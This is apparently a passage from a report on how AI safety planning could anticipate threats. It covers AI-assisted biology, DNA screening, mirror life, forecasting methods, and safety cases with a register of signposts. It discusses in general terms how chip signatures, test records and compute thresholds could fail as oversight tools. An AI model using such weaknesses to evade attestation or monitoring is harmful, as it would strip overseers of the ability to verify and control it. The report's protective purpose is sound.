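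Training Evo 2 took about a fifth of the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and would cost around $3 million on rented H100 chips. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 20 times that amount, but the threshold no longer applied once the order was revoked.

Researchers at the Arc Institute have used such models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked. The novelty of the designs is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) compares the model to one that has studied many copies of a famous poem and writes a variation on it when given the opening line. On this account, the experiment is weak evidence that AI can invent a new virus, though eukaryote would still like researchers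 to stop. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

Some developers withhold some details of their biological AI tools, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct these tools from what is public. If agents become good at this, keeping a tool private will not delay misuse for as long.

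### What novices achieved with AI

The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the scorers didn't know who had used AI.

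Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but even this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

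The trial is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. On the other hand, the participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, so somebody starting from nothing would have a harder time.

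The participants lacked hands-on skill, but they were also held back by bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often been wrong. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right preparations, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into their final attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger benefit.

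AI helps novices much more with work on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. In an AISI study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan. If 10% of non-experts could write one without AI, about 34% could with it.

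Biosecurity specialists disagree about how long a lack of practical skill will remain a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since most participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks but very few completed the whole sequence.

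Automation could eventually reduce the skill users need. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, stock it and deal with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with experiments.

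### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA can lower p by screening each order for dangerous sequences and checking who placed it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how this screening began in the United States as a voluntary industry practice and became government policy, with similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. Foreign suppliers may follow American rules to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

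The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening systems that a government agency has tested. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. It doesn't apply to privately funded buyers, but bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

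The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, they would stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of such orders, assuming the orders were spread evenly among suppliers. That would cut p by a factor of about 3.6, which is valuable but not enough to cancel a tenfold rise.

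Design models could also help with screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an early Google DeepMind system, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

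In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts their number at 38. Immune systems, and many of the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check, recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might escape most of these defences, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. The group asked funders not to support attempts to make such organisms. One member, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

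Other scientists have largely accepted the warning. The title of *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) comes from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who was describing what nearly everyone in the field believes. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want governments to ban the research or restrict it heavily. Deciding where to stop is difficult because individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines and are harmless compared with a mirror organism.

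Existing rules may also work poorly for such organisms. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight based on known organisms and sequences is poorly suited to synthetic cells, and that regulators should look at what a system can do. The same reasoning applies to a mirror bacterium, which would have no natural relative on a regulator's list.

No AI failure can release a mirror organism today, because nobody knows how to make one. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. If they did, D could be far larger than for any natural disease, and nobody could recall an organism already spreading through soil and water. A ban is easier to agree on now, while no company or army depends on the technology.

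### Vaccines, early detection and protective equipment

The same advances in biology can also reduce p and D. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to strengthen biological defences deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. For example, University of Cambridge scientists used AI to design an experimental vaccine against many coronaviruses. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines* (Cara, 2026) reports that the vaccine appeared safe in its first human trial and produced an immune response to several of them. Larger trials still have to show that it prevents disease. A vaccine that already covers a whole family of viruses would save the months developers otherwise need after an outbreak begins.

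Earlier detection can make a large difference because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak t days sooner reduces the number of people infected at that point by a factor of 2^(t/5), so finding it 17 days sooner reduces the number about tenfold. Cheaper DNA sequencing helps detect outbreaks sooner because laboratories can use it to look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage. Good respirators filter out airborne particles whatever the pathogen, so governments can stockpile them for hospital, food and power workers before they know what the next threat will be.

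In the invented example, screening that cut p by a factor of 3.6 and detection that cut D tenfold would reduce expected deaths from 10,000 a year to about 280. Developers would then need to make failures only about three times rarer, instead of a hundred times rarer. These defences would help much less against a mirror bacterium, which could survive outside its hosts and attack crops as well as people.

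## Horizon scanning and forecasting methods and their track record

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave governments years to respond. Alignment researchers would want similarly early warning of a new kind of chip or an attack on a digital signature scheme. Horizon scanning is the search for developments that few people have noticed. Forecasting is used to estimate whether and when a development will happen, once someone has thought to ask about it.

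### How a horizon scan works

Some of the best-documented horizon scans are in conservation biology. William Sutherland of Cambridge University started them after new biofuel policies surprised conservationists. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme, and the EU followed with similar policies, before conservationists had discussed the possible environmental harm. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, suggest that conservationists could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking. Sutherland's group has run a scan every year since 2009.

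Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the process:

1. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect wildlife within 5 to 10 years. They asked for ideas through their own networks, consulting about 700 people.
2. The organisers merged duplicates and removed issues outside the scan's scope, which cut 96 submissions to 88.
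3. Each panellist privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers gave out the list in three different orders, because people get tired of scoring.
4. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and kept 35 issues for discussion. They usually dropped an issue if more than 55% of the panel had already heard of it.
5. Panellists studied four or five issues that they hadn't submitted, debated all 35 at a workshop and scored them again.
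6. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks became the published list. Using the median stops one enthusiast from pushing an issue onto it.

Two of the 15 issues also matter for alignment: low-power optical AI chips and mirror molecules. The chips interested the ecologists because they could save energy and help monitor wildlife, but an alignment researcher would ask whether anyone could read the weights. Alignment researchers could therefore start by reading other fields' lists, which takes little effort. These lists don't always give early warning, though, since the mirror-life entry appeared about a year after the warning in *Science*.

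### Ten years after the first scan

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed the first scan's 15 topics through a decade of scientific papers and news reports. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good result, but the review covered only the topics that the panel chose, so it doesn't show how much the selection process contributed. If most of the rejected topics also became important, the scoring and debate added little. The review also can't show what the panel never thought of. Scans can miss the most important part of an issue even when they list it. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that an earlier South African scan, done before Covid-19, flagged diseases that spread from animals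 to people but didn't consider how a pandemic would affect conservation.

Horizon scans are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Ten Years On* also looked at 12 conservation organisations and found that the share working on a topic rose for nine of the 15 topics and fell for six. Some of those six may never have become important. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence nearly seven years before ChatGPT, but its organisers say they can't tell whether listing an issue affects what happens next. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scans are meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That aim is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how much scans have improved conservationists' preparedness.

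### Panels that answer twice

The private scoring and rescoring in these scans come from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them a summary of everyone's answers, and ask the same questions again. For each topic, the panel produces a median date and a range.

Japan has run national Delphi surveys since 1971. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, examined how a second round changed the answers. The median date shifted for about 20% of topics, usually to two or three years later, and the range of dates narrowed to about five years for about half of the topics. A narrower range means the experts agree more, but they could all be wrong. Panels answer only the questions on the form, so a development the organisers haven't thought of gets no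 date.

### Checking old forecasts

Expert panels scored poorly in the largest check of long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

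| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The difference between the top and bottom rows may reflect the subject and the forecasters as much as the method. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and half the successes in the top row came from one NASA document. That document was right 68% of the time, while a UN study of agriculture that also used numerical trends was right 20% of the time.

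Many old forecasts are also too vague to judge. The RAND panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Its prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984 could describe the bazooka, which dates from 1942. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that we can learn very little from such exercises, partly because forecasters rarely gave probabilities and nobody compared their answers with a simple baseline.

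*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, was more favorable to experts. It found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while numerical methods were better at predicting the date. This suggests asking experts which developments to watch for and using data to estimate when those developments will arrive.

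Data are most useful where progress has been steady. Albright (2002) had eight experts judge 100 predictions for the year 2000 from a book published in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the clear trends in cost and performance that computing already had by 1967. Forecasters may therefore do better with chip efficiency than with theories of how the cortex learns, which have no trend to extrapolate. Success rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts from the 1990s, but experts rated how accurate each statement was, which is a different test from Mullins's.

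### The tournament of 2022

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score worst. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 2.3% chance scores 0.95, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

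The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 169 participants, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions). They worked in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have answers.

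Both groups badly underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts look better here, but they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts may simply be optimistic about their own fields, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

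Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suited the simple methods. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose view of extinction risk to trust.

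### Programs that read papers and patents

Software can read far more papers than a panel can. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried to build such software in a programme called FUSE. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes a system that would take in scientific papers and patents in English and at least two other languages, group documents that seemed to belong to an emerging technology, and nominate the most promising groups, with evidence, for analysts to study. The page calls checking the system against real-world data a vital challenge but gives no accuracy figures. By 2020, IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed FUSE as past research.

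FUSE depended on the hypothesis that new technologies leave traces in public documents, but some leave very few. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics* points out that the scientific literature favours subjects that are easy to fund and publish. Companies and militaries also keep some of their best work secret.

Language models can now read papers for horizon scanning, but they are much better at narrowing down a large set of papers than at predicting which ones will have a high impact. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) tested three models on biotechnology papers, measuring impact by the number of patents that cited each paper. The 1% of papers that the models ranked highest included more high-impact papers than a random selection would, but the models were poor at estimating the impact of an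 individual paper. Patent citations would also be a bad guide to which research matters for alignment, because people rarely patent attacks on ciphers or theories of the cortex.

*BackTrend* (2026) tests whether AI systems can find weak signals, the early hints of a new direction in research. The best system had an F1 score of 10.1%. F1 combines the share of a system's suggestions that are right with the share of true signals that it finds. A system that suggests 20 signals and matches two of the 20 in the answer key would score 10%. The systems found new problems more easily than new solutions. This is a drawback for alignment because a working method for training analog chips, for example, would be a new solution.

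*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months too late on average, and the other five models' predictions were also late. The newest models may do better, but GPT-5.4 was no better at the yes-or-no questions than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

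Even a mediocre filter can save experts time. Suppose ten of the 10,000 papers published each year in the relevant fields matter to alignment, and a filter catches eight of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Reviewing the roughly 208 alerts at 20 minutes each would take an expert about 70 hours a year, which a small research group could manage. Science Service for Biodiversity's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) divided the work similarly. AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources found more than 8,000 research gaps, and experts reduced them to 127 questions.

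### Two tests from cryptography

The falling number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 was an easy case for trend extrapolation. A 2012 estimate put the requirement at about a billion physical qubits, and the 2019 estimate was 20 million, so the number had halved about every 15 months. If the trend continued,

N(t) = 20 million × 2^(−t/15),

where t is the number of months after the 2019 estimate. Six years later, N is about 700,000. The estimate published in 2025 was just under a million. Somebody with two numbers and a calculator could have predicted it roughly six years early.

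The same method gives absurd answers if extended too far. At the slower rate of the past few years, the requirement would fall to about 1,000 physical qubits around 2039, enough to make only two or three reliable qubits at today's error rates. The method also wouldn't have predicted the sudden twentyfold drop for elliptic-curve keys in 2026. A person or program reading each new quantum-computing paper would have caught it the day Google announced it.

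The AI-made results were much harder to anticipate. Someone following AI's progress in mathematics could have guessed from the Olympiad result of July 2025, a year before Claude weakened HAWK, that AI would affect cryptanalysis, which is largely mathematics. But nothing in the trend pointed to HAWK. Monitoring the literature would have given no warning, because Anthropic's announcement was the first public sign of the HAWK result. The only trace in the literature of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI still haven't described was the absence of cryptography from OpenAI's long list of mathematics papers. Such absences can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

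| Method | Falling qubit estimates | AI-made cryptographic results |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan | Probably dropped as too well known | Perhaps seven months before HAWK, with the right panel |
| Delphi panel | Rough dates, revised only when the panel meets | Nothing, unless the topic was on the form |
| Tournament | Useful probabilities, if somebody asked | Probabilities that were probably too low |
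| Trend extrapolation | About six years early | About a year of general warning |
| Literature monitoring | Each new estimate on the day it appeared | No warning of HAWK, and only a gap for the rest |

These judgements were made with hindsight, and the entry for a horizon scan is the most generous. It assumes that in autumn 2025 a cryptographer and somebody who tested AI models were on the same panel, and that the other members ranked their idea highly. The entry for tournaments reflects the 2022 results and forecasters' similar underestimate before the Riemann proof. No single method would have done well on both cases, mainly because one required somebody to keep measuring a known quantity and the other to think of a new possibility.

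### A scan for alignment researchers

An alignment scan should therefore keep one list of new issues and another of well-known ones, such as the qubit estimates. The panel would score and debate the new issues, as in the conservation scans. It would track a number for each well-known issue and update it, instead of dropping the issue for lack of novelty. The panel should also record which assumption each entry threatens, so that it doesn't collect interesting science that affects no safety method.

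| Assumption at risk | Fields to watch | People likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read and copy weights | Analog, photonic and spiking chips, cultured neurons | Device physicists, engineers who test chips |
| Dangerous AI needs a lot of traceable compute | Chip efficiency, lithography, how the brain learns | Chip-factory engineers, computational neuroscientists |
| Encryption and signatures hold | Cryptography, quantum computing, complexity theory | Cryptanalysts, error-correction researchers |
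| Human judgement stays stable | Brain implants, drugs, genetics | Neurosurgeons, clinical-trial reviewers |
| People can recover from one failure | Synthetic biology | Staff who screen DNA orders |

About 30 people would be enough, with two or three from each row and the rest from alignment, AI testing and regulation. Recruiting them may be the hardest part. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to find people who understand a wide range of new technologies. It is less clear how much the exact mix matters. *Ten Years On* found little relationship between panellists' expertise and the topics they chose, but the organisers of the South African scan think their group's make-up probably influenced the results. Panellists' ideas come largely from their contacts, so knowing many people outside AI is probably more important than having a specialist in every subject. *Bioengineering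 horizon scan 2020* moved in this direction by expanding from 27 participants in Britain and the United States to 38 in 13 countries.

A yearly scan is too slow for fields in which AI systems do the research. A development that appears at a random time waits six months on average for the next workshop, and the conservation panel took nearly three more months to publish. Only four months separated Claude's attack on HAWK from Anthropic's lattice papers. A short quarterly scan of cryptography and AI-assisted biology, published within a month, would cut the average delay from about nine months to two and a half. Neuroscience and chip manufacturing move more slowly, so a full yearly scan should be enough for them.

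None of this needs much money. The conservation scan had a budget of £9,000 a year in 2019, which presumably did not cover the panellists' time. If 30 experts each gave six days a year at £800 a day, their time would cost £144,000.

The organisers should also make it possible to find out whether the scan works. Each issue needs a precisely worded question, a date and a probability from every panellist. Reviewers should later check the rejected issues as well as the chosen ones, and ask specialists what the panel missed. Two or three years is long enough for a first check in fast-moving fields.

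### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Most entries would be safe to publish, because they would name a danger without explaining how to cause it. The bioengineering scan openly listed malicious uses of neurochemicals among its 20 issues. But the 2026 conservation scan dropped one issue that raised ethical concerns and replaced it with the next one on its list.

The call for ideas, which comes long before publication, may be the riskiest step. If panellists use email and social media to ask hundreds of people for ways to defeat a safety method, a dangerous answer could spread before any organiser sees it. The public call should ask only which field an advance might come from and which assumption it threatens. Anyone with sensitive details could then give them to two or three screeners who have handled such material before.

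If a scan produces a dangerous finding, the people running it could publish the advice without the method. For example, they could recommend that chips sold after a certain date use hash-based signatures. Manufacturers could act on that advice, and attackers would learn fairly little from it. Google did much the same with its elliptic-curve estimate.

Secrecy would make the scan harder to check, since the organisers could later claim to have predicted anything. They could prevent this by publishing a hash of each sealed entry, which would reveal any later change. Adding random text to each entry before hashing it would keep outsiders from using the hash to confirm guesses about its contents. Every sealed entry should also have a date on which the screeners reconsider whether to release it.

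A discovery about how the brain learns would be harder to handle. The original paper would probably already be public, and an entry explaining its importance might alert developers who had overlooked it. The screeners could send the entry privately to government evaluators and independent safety researchers. They should be more hesitant to send it to AI companies, which would be best placed to build what it describes.

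## From a warning sign to a decision

People who receive a scan's warnings will act faster if they have already agreed how to respond to each event. RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning, a way to reach such agreements, while helping the US Army look as far as 30 years ahead. The Army had been planning for a single future extrapolated from current trends, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc showed how badly that could fail.

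### Planning around assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the method into five steps. A later book by James Dewar, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates them with a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

1. List the plan's assumptions, which are statements about the future that it relies on. The dinner plan assumes that the guest is free, that the evening will be warm and that the guest likes seafood.
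2. Pick out the load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, which means that some plausible event within the planning period could make them fail.
3. Name signposts, which are events or measurements that clearly show an assumption weakening. A forecast of rain is a signpost for the patio.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold. Booking a table is one, and so is repairing an unreliable car.
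5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for failure. The host could ask a neighbour today whether a second car will be free on Friday.

The first step is harder than it looks, because most assumptions are unwritten. RAND's page introducing the book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Outsiders often notice these assumptions first. For example, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had assumed in its published thinking that AI will have no abrupt phase changes. He objected that existing precautions might stop working from one model to the next.

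Dewar's team looked for vulnerable assumptions by asking 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army should do. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter most. Alignment researchers could do the same, and "Can anyone copy the most capable system?" would be a good first question.

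The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used similar reasoning when it considered building an expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The plan assumed high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet supplies. Shell's planners watched for a reforming Soviet leader as a signpost and named Mikhail Gorbachev as a candidate. They also hedged by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, Shell bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

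Successes like this are more likely than failures to end up in books about planning. Dewar concedes that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count. Dewar and colleagues suggest judging the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test. They also warn against shortening the list of assumptions by multiplying importance by probability. By that measure, the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have looked too unlikely to keep on the list.

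Planners using the method normally consider one failed assumption at a time, because six assumptions can fail in 63 combinations. That shortcut is risky for AI, since a more capable model could break a signature scheme and speed up research on learning algorithms in the same year. Planners should at least examine the combinations of failures that share a cause.

### Safety cases and what defeats them

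A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system.

A defeater is anything that would weaken the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Suppose a developer claims that a model rarely misbehaves, because testers saw no failures in 3,000 trials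 of a saved copy:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Users might report several serious failures.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Somebody might be able to forge the signed test records.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The model might run on chips where it keeps learning, so the trials describe a version that no longer exists.

New hardware mainly creates undercutting defeaters, which are easy to overlook because every test result remains true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that developers search for defeaters systematically and record how they dealt with each one. Developers can show that a defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument.

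One weak assumption can substantially lower confidence in an argument's conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument with seven independent parts, all of which must be true. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If one part were the claim that chip signatures are secure, and confidence in it fell to 90%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86%.

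OpenAI has begun to use parts of this approach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for immediately pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

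That plan covers only problems that somebody notices. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and neglect the rest of its life. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. Updating safety cases continuously would be difficult, because *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) predicts that it would produce more evidence than developers could handle without better software. Gohar and colleagues add that existing methods for continuous updating need triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes in a system's surroundings.

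Assumption-based planning can supply the missing triggers. Each signpost would be tied to a specific defeater, so the developer would know which one to reconsider and would not have to reread the whole argument whenever a physics paper appeared. Safety documents need such prompts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting a safety framework that dated mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

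### A register of six assumptions

A register lists the signposts and responses in one place. The trigger levels here are judgements, and another group could reasonably choose different ones. Where possible, the levels are set to be reached well before the method would fail, so that people have time to respond.

| Subject | Signpost | Trigger level | Methods affected | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
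| Analog hardware | Size of the largest network that engineers have trained on analog devices without a digital copy | 1 million weights (experiments so far have trained about 4,000) | Interpretability, replayed tests | Buyers require read-out circuits and a stored copy of the weights |
| Compute thresholds | Training compute of a model that sets a performance record | Less than 10^26 operations (already reached) | State AI laws, monitoring of large clusters | Regulators add capability tests |
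| Brain-like algorithms | ARC-AGI-3 score of a system that learned without human text, using under 10^24 operations | 60%, roughly GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup | Compute thresholds, post-training, reading a model's reasoning | Government evaluators privately repeat the result |
| Emulation | How often a whole-mouse brain model predicts the effect of silencing chosen neurons | 80% of trials (nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain) | Human oversight rules, repeated stress tests | Legislators settle the legal status of emulations |
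| Signatures | Logical qubits in one quantum computer, or steps in the best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | 300 qubits, or under 2^100 steps (2^128 for the best published attack) | Attestation, firmware updates, treaty records | Regulators stop approving chips with only an elliptic-curve key |
| Human oversight | Change in overseers' preferences when they re-rate 400 archived comparisons | 10 percentage points | Training on human ratings, release decisions | The developer stops changing the model's values until an unenhanced panel has reviewed the shift |

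The compute row has already reached its trigger because of better algorithms, not new chips. The response should be the same whatever the cause, since a threshold that misses record-setting models needs supplementing. Dewar and colleagues expect many assumptions to need several signposts, and this one should also have a signpost for hardware. A good choice would be the power needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, with a trigger at 1 megawatt. The latest Nvidia chips need about 5 megawatts for such a run in 8-bit arithmetic.

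Precise wording prevents false alarms. Eon Systems' virtual fly would have triggered an entry worded only as "the first whole-brain emulation." The number of logical qubits could mislead in the same way, so the full entry should also include how long the qubits must stay accurate.

Signposts should also be hard to fake. The one in the signature row is weak in this respect because the AI companies most likely to find an attack could benefit from hiding it. For regulators to learn of such discoveries, the law would have to require companies to report them privately.

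Every row also needs a named person who can order the response. Under OpenAI's new guidelines, according to 卜, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A regulator could similarly let its approval of a chip expire if nobody has reviewed the signature row that year.

### When to prepare early

Some responses take too long to begin after a signpost appears. An organisation should prepare early if two conditions hold. The expected benefit must exceed the cost,

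p × L × s > c,

where p is the probability that the assumption fails, L is the loss if it does, s is the share of the loss that preparation would avert and c is the cost. Preparation must also take longer than the warning would allow.

Suppose a signature scheme has a 5% chance of failing while chips rely on it. The failure would cause a loss of 100 units, and preparation would avert 30% of that loss. Preparing is then worth 0.05 × 100 × 0.30 = 1.5 units. A plan meets the first condition if it costs 1 unit, but not if it costs 2.

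Suppose the 1-unit plan takes three years. If the signpost would give five years' warning, the organisation can wait for it and will probably never have to spend the money. If it would give only one year, the organisation has to start now.

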